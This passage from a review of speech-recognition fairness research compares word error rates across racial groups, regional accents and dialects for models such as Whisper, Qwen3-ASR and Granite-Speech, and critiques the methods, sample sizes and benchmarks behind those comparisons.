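| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | White, 3.0% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
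| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | White, 2.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | Asian, 3.4% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | Asian, 5.3% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | Pacific Islander, 5.3% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models, and the difference from white speakers was statistically clear in eight. In the ninth, Whisper-large-v3, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 9.6–10.8% for Black speakers and 8.2–10.6% for white speakers.

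The ratio of Black to white error rates is nearly twice as high for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B as for wav2vec 2.0, but the ratio doesn't show that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes about a fifth as many errors for Black speakers. Its gap between the two groups is also much smaller, at 5.7 points compared with 15.3. The gap in points, however, doesn't show how unequal the remaining errors are. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes about one error in 36 words for white users and one in 12 for Black users.

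Ginjala and colleagues measure fairness by the ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's, and often neither group is white. The best-served group was Asian in five models and white in three. Whisper-large-v3 therefore has a ratio of 3.1 even though its error rates for Black and white speakers are almost the same.

That near-equality may be an artefact. Veliche and colleagues tested Whisper-small on the same dataset and found error rates of 17.0% for Black speakers, close to the table's 18.6%, but only 4.5% for white speakers, less than half the table's 10.5%. The model and the recordings are the same, so the extra errors for white speakers must come from how Ginjala and colleagues ran or scored the model. Long recordings are one possible cause. Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time, so a set-up that used only the first 30 seconds of each recording would lose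 every later word. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) discarded recordings shorter than half a second or longer than 30 seconds, and white speakers had made 27 of the 54 discarded recordings but only a fifth of the dataset. Lost endings would probably explain only part of the difference. Whatever the cause, the table is not good evidence that Whisper-large-v3 has closed the racial gap.

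Combining accuracy and fairness in one score doesn't solve these problems. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on a tenth of Fair-Speech. Whisper-tiny, with a WER of 24%, gets a fairness score of 65 out of 100, while Whisper-medium, with a WER of 6%, gets 57. This is partly because the formula gives a model's best-served group 100 and its worst-served group 0, then places the others in between, so a gap of one point and a gap of thirty initially look the same. The combined score, which divides fairness by WER, does put Whisper-medium first.

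### Do pretrained language models widen the gap?

Ginjala and colleagues concluded that the newest generation of models does not have the widest racial gaps, because Granite-Speech-8B has a worst-to-best ratio of 2.3, while the three Whisper models have ratios between 3.1 and 4.0. The newest generation should have the widest gaps if pretrained language models standardised what AAE speakers say.

The ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates is between 2.4 and 3.7 for the Qwen and Canary models, higher than for any Whisper model in the table. But this comparison relies on the doubtful Whisper figures for white speakers. With the rates that Veliche and colleagues measured, the ratio is 3.8 for Whisper-small and 2.4 for Whisper-large-v2, about the same range as for the newer models. A model with a pretrained language model also has the lowest error rate for Black speakers in the table. The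 evidence therefore gives no sign that these language models make recognition worse for Black speakers, and little sign that they make it more equal.

The models also differ in their encoders and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model. It also can't rule out that the language models were trained on Wikipedia text containing the Common Voice sentences. Ginjala and colleagues reply that memorised text should have helped all groups equally, and that the newer models kept their lead even when parts of the audio were missing. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* describes a more direct protection, which uses private recordings of Australian, Canadian, Indian and American speakers reading aloud, with one to one and a half hours per accent.

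Ginjala and colleagues thought that how a model processes audio mattered more than the size of its language model. The adapter that links the encoder to the language model condenses the audio into a limited number of units. Using fewer units reduces the computation needed but may discard fine details of pronunciation that distinguish words in an unfamiliar accent. Among models of roughly two billion parameters, the worst-to-best ratio across Common Voice accents was 1.8 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which compresses the audio least, 2.0 for Canary-Qwen, and 3.3 for Granite-Speech-2B, which compresses it most.

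The pattern is based on three models from three developers, and the models differ in much more than compression. It also does not hold within the Qwen family, where the smaller model compresses the audio no more than the larger one but has a ratio of 2.7. For ethnicity the order reverses, with a ratio of 2.5 for Granite-Speech-2B and 3.0 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

Three of the four researchers then tested the idea in a controlled experiment. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B at five levels of compression, from 168 audio units per ten seconds down to 63, and kept everything else the same. They also repeated the training with different random seeds, which nobody expects to affect fairness. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order in which the model receives its examples.

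The random seed affected fairness more than compression did on most measures. Across six seeds at one level of compression, the WER for Black speakers on Fair-Speech varied by 4.7 points. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8%. For accents on Common Voice the shares were 91% and 1%, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Compression mattered more for the gender and age gaps. The usual check, WER on a standard set of clearly read audiobooks, would not have revealed these differences, because it varied by only 0.04 points across the six seeds, while WER on Common Voice varied by 8.6.

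When the training audio was roughly doubled and made more varied, the random seed no longer mattered more than compression on most measures, but it still did for accents. The experiment adapted an existing model to new compression levels, so compression might still matter more in a model trained that way from the beginning. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the April study, which included only one trained copy of each model. The researchers found that only 5 of the 36 possible pairs of models differed clearly in their accent gaps. On Fair-Speech, which has far more labelled recordings, between 47% and 78% of pairs did, depending on the measure. The study's claim about compression is therefore a hypothesis. Its finding about Black speakers doesn't depend on a single training run, because it appeared in all nine models.

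### Invented words on Indian-accented speech

Whisper-large-v3 had a higher WER on Indian-accented recordings in Common Voice (19.0%) than Whisper-medium (13.2%) or Whisper-small (17.6%), although larger models usually make fewer errors. Ginjala and colleagues traced the increase to inserted words. Whisper-large-v3 inserted 9.62 words for every 100 words spoken, compared with 1.53 for the medium model and 3.22 for the small one. In one recording, the speaker read a sentence about an officer called Boyd, and the model wrote "the 1st day of" over and over. On American accents, it inserted fewer than 1 word per 100. It also substituted wrong words less often than the smaller models did (8.3%, compared with 10.0% for the medium model and 12.9% for the small one).

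Whisper's decoder tends to hallucinate like this when the audio provides little usable information. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that Whisper-large-v3 produced words for 62% of 42 recordings that contained only background room sound. Speech in an unfamiliar accent might provide similarly little information to the decoder.

The evidence that Whisper-large-v3 hallucinates more on Indian accents is weak. The 511 Indian-accented recordings contained 5,154 words, to which the model added 495. Ginjala and colleagues let it write up to 440 tokens (words or pieces of words) per recording, so one or two recordings on which it got stuck repeating itself could account for most of the added words. They calculated a confidence interval for the word error rate by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recordings, with some recordings appearing several times in a sample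 and others not at all. The interval ran from 9.5% to 43.5%, which suggests that the result depended on how often a sample included a few recordings with very many errors. For Whisper-medium, the interval ran only from 11.8% to 14.6%.

Fair-Speech has thousands of recordings for most groups, so a single loop affects each group's rate less. Whisper-large-v3 inserted 1.25 words per 100 for Black speakers and 0.64 for white speakers, and Whisper-small inserted 3.37 and 0.78. Unequal insertion therefore does occur in a larger sample, though at rates far below 9.62%. Insertions include ordinary mistakes, such as transcribing one word as two, as well as invented phrases.

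Tests on trimmed recordings of people reading aloud probably find few hallucinations, and could miss most of those that users of a live service would encounter. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for long repetitions and for words transcribed where nobody was speaking. Only 1 in 8,000 recordings from a clean, curated collection had either error, compared with more than half of those from a collection of unedited YouTube audio.

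### Noise, silence and missing sound

Ginjala and colleagues also damaged the recordings in four ways, each at three levels. They added background noise, added echo, inserted silence at a random point, or blanked out short stretches.

Severe damage to the audio usually made the groups look more equal. When the researchers masked 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the worst-to-best ratio between ethnic groups fell in all nine models, to between 36% and 79% of its original value. This is mostly because no model can recognize missing words, so masking adds many errors for every group. It raised the overall WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B by about 29 points, from 4.7% to 33.9%. If every group's WER had risen by exactly 29 points, the rates for white and Black speakers would have gone from 2.8% and 8.5% to 31.8% and 37.5%. The ratio would have fallen from 3.0 to 1.2, even though the gap would still have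 been 5.7 points.

A ratio can fall while the gap in points grows. Kolluri and colleagues connected Whisper's encoder to a language model and removed encoder layers to reduce the computation the system needed, retraining the connection each time. Removing eight of the largest encoder's 32 layers raised WER from 27.2% to 51.0% for Black speakers and from 13.7% to 26.5% for Asian speakers. The ratio fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92, while the gap grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points.

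Kolluri and colleagues emphasise that removing only two layers improved overall WER from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised WER for Black speakers by 0.9 points. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed the harm. However, Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, and WER for Black speakers varied by much more than 0.9 points in the seed experiment, which used a similar kind of system. The evidence that removing more layers widens the gap is more convincing, because the gap grew at every step.

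Moderate noise had a different effect from masking. With background noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for American accents, so the gap roughly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points. Ginjala and colleagues report a larger change in the ratio of the highest error rate for any accent to the lowest, from 1.8 to 3.0, but this depends on 51 recordings of African accents and 99 of Canadian accents. The Canadian error rate fell when they added the noise, presumably by chance.

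Lengthening the recordings by 25% with silence raised the ratio of Whisper-small's worst accent error rate to its best from 3.2 to 15, because its error rate for African accents quadrupled. With more silence, the ratio fell almost to its original level. For Whisper-large-v3, adding 75% silence lowered the WER for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5% but raised it for English accents from 7.7% to 30.4%. Ginjala and colleagues interpret this as silence moving the model's bias from one group to another. A simpler explanation is that silence triggers a few long repetition loops in the output, and that in groups this small, those loops determine which accent has the highest error rate.

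Repetition was common enough to measure reliably. With 30% of the audio masked on Fair-Speech, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetitive loops, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353, only 3% of them in loops. A pretrained language model did not always prevent loops, which made up about half of the Granite models' insertions.

### Separating overlapping groups

In May 2026 Herron and colleagues used Fair-Speech to show how a dataset's make-up can produce misleading gaps. When the data are analysed one label at a time, men appear to have about twice the error rate of women, people aged 31 to 45 appear harder to transcribe than anyone older or younger, and native English speakers appear to do slightly worse than average. The age result is suspicious because voices change little in middle age, and the native-speaker result conflicts with most other studies, which find that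 native speakers do better.

The likely cause is that the demographic categories are correlated. Men made far more of the recordings by Black participants than women did, while the reverse is true for Asian participants. Comparing men and women in Fair-Speech therefore partly compares Black and Asian speakers. Black participants are also mostly native English speakers, which raises the average error rate for native speakers.

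Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women on Fair-Speech, but 8.0% for both on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues suggested that Fair-Speech's controlled prompts had revealed an acoustic difference that the varied sentences of Common Voice had masked. The uneven mix of men and women in each ethnic group is the better explanation, because the prompts did not control what people said.

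Herron and colleagues tested Whisper-medium and two versions of wav2vec. They removed outliers and noisy recordings, averaged errors by speaker, and compared only groups that differed in one respect, such as men and women of the same ethnicity, age, income and first language. The general effects of age and gender disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates than average and white speakers had lower ones. Among native English speakers, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in every model, and they alone accounted for the apparent disadvantage of native speakers.

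The reanalysis makes the racial gap more credible, but it doesn't prove that age and gender are irrelevant, though Herron and colleagues come close to saying so. The 593 speakers are divided by four age bands, two genders, seven ethnicities, three income levels and whether they are native speakers, which gives 336 possible combinations. Many of these must be empty or contain only one or two people, so a real but modest gender gap could easily go unnoticed. Herron and colleagues found large differences between men and women in some subgroups, in both directions, which could be real or noise.

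Small groups also undermine some of the results by first language. Ginjala and colleagues report that Whisper-small had a WER of 14.3% for native French speakers and 1.0% for native speakers of Filipino, and they describe Whisper as extremely sensitive to first language. They included every language with at least 50 recordings. The average participant made 45, so some languages may be represented by only one or two people.

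### How many speakers are enough?

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers $n$ that each group needs:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap in average WER that the researchers hope to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of speakers' error rates within a group. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. One depends on the risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, usually 5%, and the other on the chance they want of detecting a real gap, usually 80%.

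For a gap of 0.1 (ten percentage points) and a spread of 0.15, the part of the formula without the $z$ values is 2 × 0.0225 / 0.01 = 4.5. Herron and colleagues say they use a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in one direction only. The $z$ values are then 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18, so each group needs 4.5 × 6.18, or about 28, speakers. Their answer is 35, which matches a two-sided test, where the first value is 1.96 and the squared sum is 7.85. A two-sided test is safer unless the researchers have decided in advance which group they expect to do worse.

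Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many speakers, so detecting a five-point gap with the same spread in individual error rates takes about 141 per group. Fair-Speech's Black and white groups are just about large enough for that. Its Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander groups are too small to compare reliably with each other, even if the gap is ten points. Tests of more accurate systems may need fewer speakers, because individual error rates tend to vary less when they are all low.

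Collecting more recordings from the same people helps only a little, because it improves the estimate of each person's error rate but doesn't reduce the differences between people. Confidence intervals that treat every recording as independent, as those of Ginjala and colleagues do, can therefore be too narrow on Fair-Speech, where each person made dozens of recordings. In their September study, they write that they couldn't correct for this because Fair-Speech has no speaker identifier. But Meta's page refers to numbered participants, and Herron and colleagues averaged by speaker, so it is unclear why the two teams differ.

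The September study had a better solution for Common Voice, combining all parts of the dataset into a larger accent test with 8,998 recordings from 6,048 people, about 1,500 for each accent. This made the confidence interval for the worst-to-best ratio nine times narrower. But the variation between training seeds hardly changed, because testing one copy of a model on more people can't show how another copy would perform.

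## Comparisons across regional Englishes and the dialects of other languages

Most of the tests above compared groups in the United States. Researchers have made similar comparisons for British, African and Indian English, for English spoken as a second language, and for other languages such as Dutch. They usually find gaps, some larger than the racial gap in the United States. But in several tests, people with regional or foreign accents did as well as speakers of the standard variety, or better.

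### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

In October 2026 Metzger and colleagues published a test of whether accuracy gaps shrink as new systems replace old ones. They ran 16 systems, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual (November 2025), on four collections of accented English, which they divided into eight datasets. Three of the collections compare Mainstream US English with the English of people who grew up speaking another language, such as Vietnamese, Korean, Cantonese or Nkore, a language of Uganda. The fourth compares Southern British English with Irish, Scottish, Welsh, Northern and Midlands accents. Nearly all the speakers are reading aloud. For each dataset, they measured the gap as the difference in word error rate (WER) between the standard accent and the accent with the highest average WER.

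The average gap across the systems ranged from 9 points for Irish compared with Southern British English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The researchers correlated the size of the gap with the order of release, where a correlation of −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every release. They found statistically significant narrowing in only two of the eight datasets, the British and Irish one (−0.75) and a set of sentences read by non-native speakers (−0.60). In the British and Irish dataset, the gap widened again with the most recent releases and ended at 9.2 points, about its average for the whole period. In the non-native dataset, the model that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. With only 16 systems, a correlation weaker than about −0.5 would not reach significance, so the researchers could have missed slower narrowing in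 the other datasets.

The study reports gaps in percentage points rather than ratios. Many systems had error rates close to zero for Mainstream US English, so the ratios must often have been very high.

Newer systems also sometimes did worse than older ones. On one list of short sentences, the WER for Nkore speakers was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the older Whisper-large-v2. Canary-Qwen transcribed a Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", although Whisper-large-v2 had got it right more than two years earlier. To measure such setbacks, Metzger and colleagues compared each system with every earlier one and averaged the increases in WER where the newer system did worse. The average setback was larger for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. On one list, the average setback was 11.8 points for Nkore speakers and 2.3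 points for Americans. Some of this difference follows from the higher error rates for minority accents, because an error rate of 20% can vary by more points than one of 3%.

Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems. The technical reports for the 16 systems describe 61 evaluations on speech datasets, and only 12 of these used data that took accent diversity into account. The reports on Microsoft's WavLM and Meta's MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual described none of these 12. A developer who always tests mainstream American speech will notice if a new model gets worse at it, but could easily miss the same problem in Nkore-accented English. This explanation is plausible, though Metzger and colleagues did not test it by comparing developers who check accents with those who don't.

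Comparing models in order of release doesn't reliably show what users experienced. Meta built MMS and Omnilingual to cover more than a thousand languages, and someone who needed English captions in 2023 had no reason to switch from Whisper to MMS. Tracking the best system available each year would be more useful in practice. Choosing the accent with the worst results, out of as many as 22, also makes the gap larger than the one a typical non-native speaker faces. In two datasets, the comparison is weak. For unscripted speech, the whole American sample is one recording made by a member of the team. The Irish recordings are all of men, while the other British groups are half women, so the Irish gap may partly reflect gender.

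### Regional British speech

According to *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), Markl argued in 2022 that errors on British English reflect existing prejudice against non-standard varieties. An earlier paper by Markl and Lai, *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, was based on audio diaries from the Lothian Diary Project. In it, they asked evaluators to report results for each group of speakers and to read the errors as well as count them.

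Haq and colleagues at the bank NatWest tested systems that might run a voice assistant for its customers. They had 90 people read out questions about their spending, such as how much they had spent at Tesco last year. The participants described their own accents in 76 ways, which the researchers sorted into four groups of about 20 to 26 people. "Other British" includes Northern Irish, Welsh, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands accents. The table gives average error rates over six conditions, including clean audio, simulated telephone lines, background noise and competing voices.

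| Model | Southern English | Scottish | Other British | Non-British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whole recording | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, one-second chunks | 12.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Cohere's hosted model | 15.8% | 14.8% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Parakeet, before fine-tuning | 16.7% | 15.5% | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Whisper Turbo | 18.2% | 16.1% | 17.8% | 14.9% |

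Haq and colleagues write in their introduction that existing systems struggle with Scottish, Irish and Welsh accents. Their results do not support this for Scottish speakers, who had a lower error rate than Southern English speakers in eight of the eleven configurations tested. The non-British group had the lowest rate in five configurations. The "other British" group had the highest in eight, but its rate in those was at most 3.3 points above that of Southern English speakers. With so few people per group, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The labels also don't record accent strength, so a person who wrote "Scottish" might have only a slight accent.

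The clear exception is Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. When it received the audio in one-second chunks, as a live assistant would, its error rate for Scottish speakers nearly doubled, while the other groups' rates rose by one to three points. The model itself was the same, so the gap came from the choice of how to run it. Haq and colleagues don't report how many of the Scottish speakers were affected. They do say that when other voices overlapped with the speaker's, most of this configuration's errors were filler words, and important words such as "groceries" usually remained in the transcript. A few recordings full of filler might therefore explain much of the increase for Scottish speakers.

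The study included no American group. Haq and colleagues cite error rates from two public collections of read speech. In the first, the rates were 9.4% for American English and 15.2–16.6% for British varieties; in the second, they were about 11% and 14–15%. If most systems are trained mainly on American speech, a southern English accent may give its speakers little advantage in speech recognition, despite its high status in Britain.

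### African and Indian English

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 systems on English from across Africa. All five researchers work for Intron Health, which makes one of the systems, Sahara, and trained it on African speech. The table gives WER by country or region for Sahara and four systems from other companies.

| Model | Nigeria | Ghana | Kenya | Uganda | South Africa | North Africa |
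|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 26.5% | 27.2% | 16.7% | 16.2% | 19.9% | 20.7% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 26.8% | 22.1% | 18.5% | 21.5% | 25.2% | 21.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 26.4% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 19.3% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 40.0% | 60.4% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 60.4% | 22.4% |
| Sahara (first version) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.1% |

The table leaves out Sahara V2, which the paper presents as the best system. Five of Sahara V2's seven country scores are the same numbers, in the same order, as its scores on five of the benchmark's datasets, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

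GPT-4o Transcribe did well on Ugandan English and poorly on Kenyan English, and the type of recording is a more likely cause than the accent. The benchmark includes noisy parliamentary debates from Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, the four countries where GPT-4o Transcribe did worst. Its WER on those debates was 64%, compared with 20% for Whisper-large-v3. The differences between countries in this benchmark therefore partly reflect whether the speech was recorded in a parliament or a quiet room.

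The content of the speech also had a large effect on accuracy. In the same collection of read speech, Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 73% on sentences full of African names and 18% on sentences with numbers. On spontaneous conversations between African speakers, its WER was 13%, slightly lower than its 16% on the AMI meetings, though meetings may be harder to transcribe than conversations between two people. Ashungafac and colleagues contrast the African results with Whisper's 2% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. That difference reflects noise and unfamiliar names as well as accent, and the African benchmark has no recordings of British or American speakers saying the same things.

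*NaijaS2ST* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It tested systems that translate spoken English into Nigerian languages, using Nigerian speakers and native speakers of Southern British English. Among systems that transcribe speech before translating it, the best generally did better with the British speakers. The main exception was translation into Yoruba, where results were notably better for Nigerian-accented English. Only four British speakers took part, so one unusually clear or unclear voice could have changed the result.

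*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) presents Intron Health's newer benchmark, which covers African languages instead of African-accented English. On mostly spontaneous speech, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a WER of 7.6% for Swahili, 26.9% for Hausa, 29.6% for Yoruba, 42.5% for Igbo and 72.9% for Fulani. Its average over 14 languages was 32.1%, almost the same as the 32.2% of Meta's largest Omnilingual model in the test, although Awobade and colleagues write that Gemini consistently lags behind models built for speech. Sahara-v2 averaged 23.8%. They cleaned two of the main datasets by checking recordings on which their best-performing model did unusually badly and removing those with poor audio or a wrong transcript. If that model was Sahara-v2, the cleaning would have favoured it, because bad recordings on which only its competitors did badly would have stayed in.

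The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that developers use to compare speech recognition systems, now also covers accented English. In May 2026 Hugging Face added private test sets, which include British speakers and conversation as well as the read speech mentioned earlier. It publishes one average for American accents and one for all others, and withholds the score for each accent to keep developers from tuning models to it. An Indian customer therefore cannot use the ranking to find out which system works best for Indian speakers. The two averages are also not directly comparable, because three of the five American sets contain conversation, which is usually harder to transcribe than reading, but only two of the six non-American sets do. The difference between the averages therefore probably understates the accent gap.

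Appen (2026), which supplied some of the recordings, reports overall error rates on the private data of 8.5% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 8.8% for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro and 9.1% for Zoom's Scribe v1. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the same three at 5.8%, 6.2% and 5.5% on the leaderboard's public English datasets. Zoom's system has the lowest error rate of the three on the public data and the highest on the private data. The private data mix accents with conversational speech, so accent may explain only part of that reversal.

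Bezzam, Banga and colleagues added test sets for Indian English and Hindi to the leaderboard in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, with 4,888 speakers from hundreds of districts, recorded on many kinds of phone. Models with almost the same overall score on Indian English differed substantially depending on where in India the speakers came from. A single figure for "Indian accents", such as the high hallucination rate that Whisper-large-v3 appeared to show, can therefore hide large regional differences. The test sets contain many speakers rather than long recordings of a few, which suits a comparison of regions.

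### Dutch in the Netherlands and Flanders

The most detailed comparison outside English is for Dutch. In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) trained a recogniser on 483 hours of speech from adults aged 18 to 65 across the Netherlands. They tested it on separate recordings of children, teenagers, people over 65 and learners of Dutch, some of them from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Each group read aloud and talked to a machine. The recogniser had a WER of 5.5% on broadcast news, but 36% on these groups' read speech and 48% on their conversations with the machine. The table gives its error rates for native speakers reading aloud.

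| Age group | West | Transitional | North | South | Flanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 7–11 | no data | 33.2% | 38.2% | 34.8% | 52.1% |
| Teenagers, 12–16 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 40.5% |
| Adults over 65 | 20.8% | 23.7% | 17.0% | 35.7% | 29.9% |

Flemish children and teenagers had by far the highest error rates for their ages, which is unsurprising because the training data contained no speech from Flanders. But among people over 65, the recogniser did worse on speakers from the southern Netherlands, which the training data did cover, than on Flemish speakers. So including some speech from a region in the training data doesn't guarantee good results for everyone who lives there.

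Speakers from the West had no consistent advantage within the Netherlands, although later work on the same recordings calls the West the core region. Northern teenagers and older adults both had lower error rates than their western counterparts. Southern teenagers had a slightly lower error rate than western ones when reading (17.9% versus 19.3%), but a clearly higher one when talking to a machine (41.1% versus 32.8%). One possible reason is that speakers can't choose regional words or grammar when reading aloud. Each of these figures is based on only about 20 people, and the figure for teenagers from the transitional region is based on four.

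Regional differences were much larger among older people. In read speech, error rates in the best and worst regions of the Netherlands differed by 19 points for people over 65 and by 6 points for teenagers. Feng and colleagues infer that older people typically have stronger regional accents. They also found that some older speakers with very high error rates did not articulate clearly, so age itself may add to the effect.

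Non-native speakers had the highest error rates overall, 55% for children and 57% for adults on read speech, compared with an average of 26% for native speakers from the Netherlands. The non-native adults' error rates were about the same at the three lowest levels of the European proficiency scale (57.2%, 56.5% and 57.0%), though the highest of these levels had only nine speakers. The reference transcripts may have contributed to the gap between native and non-native speakers. One of the researchers noticed that transcribers tended to correct native children's mistakes but wrote down adult learners' false starts word for word, which would make the learners' error rates look worse. Native children had about twice the error rate of teenagers, probably because the training data included no children, whose shorter vocal tracts and less steady pronunciation make their speech different from adults'.

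In *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, the team (Feng, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether a newer kind of system would help by training an older design with separate parts and an end-to-end network on the same Dutch speech. The newer design did not narrow the gap between the best and worst regions. Averaged over the age groups and with Flanders included, the gap was 13.2 points for the older design and 15.2 for the newer one on read speech, and 16.5 and 17.8 points on speech to a machine.

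*Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, April 2026) updated the comparison with nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The systems differed considerably in overall accuracy but had trouble with the same groups. For most systems, being a learner of Dutch or having a severe speech impairment affected accuracy more than age, gender or region did, though the evidence on impairment comes from one man. Updates did not always make a company's system more accurate for these groups or reduce the gaps between them, which agrees with Metzger and colleagues' findings for English.

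Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training data represent regional variation well. For most of the company systems this is a guess, because the companies don't publish their training data. Better evidence comes from a recogniser the researchers trained themselves, on 425 hours of speech from the Netherlands and 266 hours from Flanders. On broadcast news its WER was 5.9% for the Netherlands and 6.7% for Flanders, and on telephone conversations it was 19.5% and 22.8%. These gaps are far smaller than those in the 2021 study, whose recogniser had no Flemish training data. But the test recordings were also different and came only from adults, so the smaller gaps can't be attributed entirely to the training data.

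### Accents of Mandarin and dialects of Chinese

A comparison of regional Chinese can measure how well a system recognises Mandarin spoken with a regional accent, or how well it recognises the regional language itself. Feng, Halpern and colleagues also tested recognisers on people from seven regions of mainland China reading Mandarin aloud. In five of those regions the local languages, such as Wu or Yue (which includes Cantonese), are not forms of Mandarin. The test therefore measured how well a system recognises a Wu speaker's Mandarin, not how well it would transcribe Wu. Tencent's Hy ASR, by contrast, is intended to transcribe 13 dialect groups directly, which requires it to learn different words and grammar as well as different sounds.

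The regional labels are also approximate. The Mandarin collection records only each speaker's province, so Feng, Halpern and colleagues could not separate speakers of Hakka, another major Chinese language, from Yue and Min speakers in the same provinces. They concluded from the Dutch and Mandarin results that pronunciation differences between groups explain only a fraction of the gaps, and that each language needs its own remedies.

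### Dialects without a settled spelling

Many dialects have no agreed spelling because schools and publishers use the standard variety. This makes it hard to compare a system's accuracy on a dialect with its accuracy on the standard, since it can recognize every word correctly and still get a high word error rate (WER). Suppose that three words in a ten-word sentence each have two acceptable spellings, and that the transcriber and the system each pick between them at random. They will disagree on 1.5 words on average, which gives a WER of 15% even if the system recognizes every word. With fixed spelling, the WER would be 0%. Swiss German has a related problem because its reference transcripts are in Standard German.

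The problem also affects large languages with a long written tradition, particularly when speakers mix in English words. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues point out that English words used in Indian languages often have no standard spelling, so comparing a transcript with a single reference penalises natural variation. Their benchmark, Voice of India, contains 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversations by 36,691 speakers of 15 Indian languages, in 139 regional clusters.

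Bhogale and colleagues score each transcript against a lattice, which lists the acceptable alternatives at each point in the sentence. A word counts as an error only if it matches none of them. According to Voice of India (2026), native-speaker linguists build the lattices before any system is tested. The same transcript therefore always gets the same score, which might not be true if a language model judged each spelling during the test. Bezzam and colleagues use the same method for the Hindi set on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

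The method depends on how well the linguists know each region's usage. If they leave out a spelling that is common in one district, every system will appear to do worse on speakers from that district. If they accept too many alternatives, they may hide real mistakes. A lattice also can't correct for differences in topic or phone quality between regions, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of dialect still has to match the recordings on both.

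## Which sounds and grammar cause the errors, and where in the model

Error rates show which speakers a system transcribes badly, but not what goes wrong. To find out, linguists have gone through transcripts error by error, noting how the speaker pronounced each word and what the system wrote. In 2026, several teams also examined the numbers inside publicly downloadable models to find where the difference between two words gets lost.

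### Four ethnic groups in one region

In *Uneven success*, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) traced the errors that Microsoft's speech service made on white, African American, Mexican American ("ChicanX") and Yakama speakers in Washington State. The Yakama are a Native American nation. All the speakers came from the same region, unlike those in the 2020 audit.

Sixteen people held a conversation, played word games and read a fable aloud. The researchers checked the transcripts by hand and sorted the errors by the sound involved. Wassink (2021), in a talk of the same title, reported 1.6 errors per 100 words for white speakers, 3.6 for African American speakers, 6.3 for Yakama speakers and 6.6 for ChicanX speakers. Each group had only three to six people, so the exact ranking means little. The only statistically reliable differences were between the white speakers and the Yakama and ChicanX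 speakers. All four groups had lower error rates for the fable than for conversation, so tests on read speech probably understate the errors people encounter in everyday use.

The table gives examples from the talk.

| Pronunciation | Speaker's words | Transcript | Speaker's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pin" and "pen" sound alike | pen | pin | African American |
| Vowels change before "l" | Tyler Powell | taller dollar | African American |
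| "Th" becomes "d" | pen them | pendam | Yakama |
| "-ing" becomes "-in" | diggin' | dig in | Yakama |
| "Ch" becomes "sh" | cheat | sheet | ChicanX |
| A catch in the throat replaces "t" | a kitten | akin | ChicanX |
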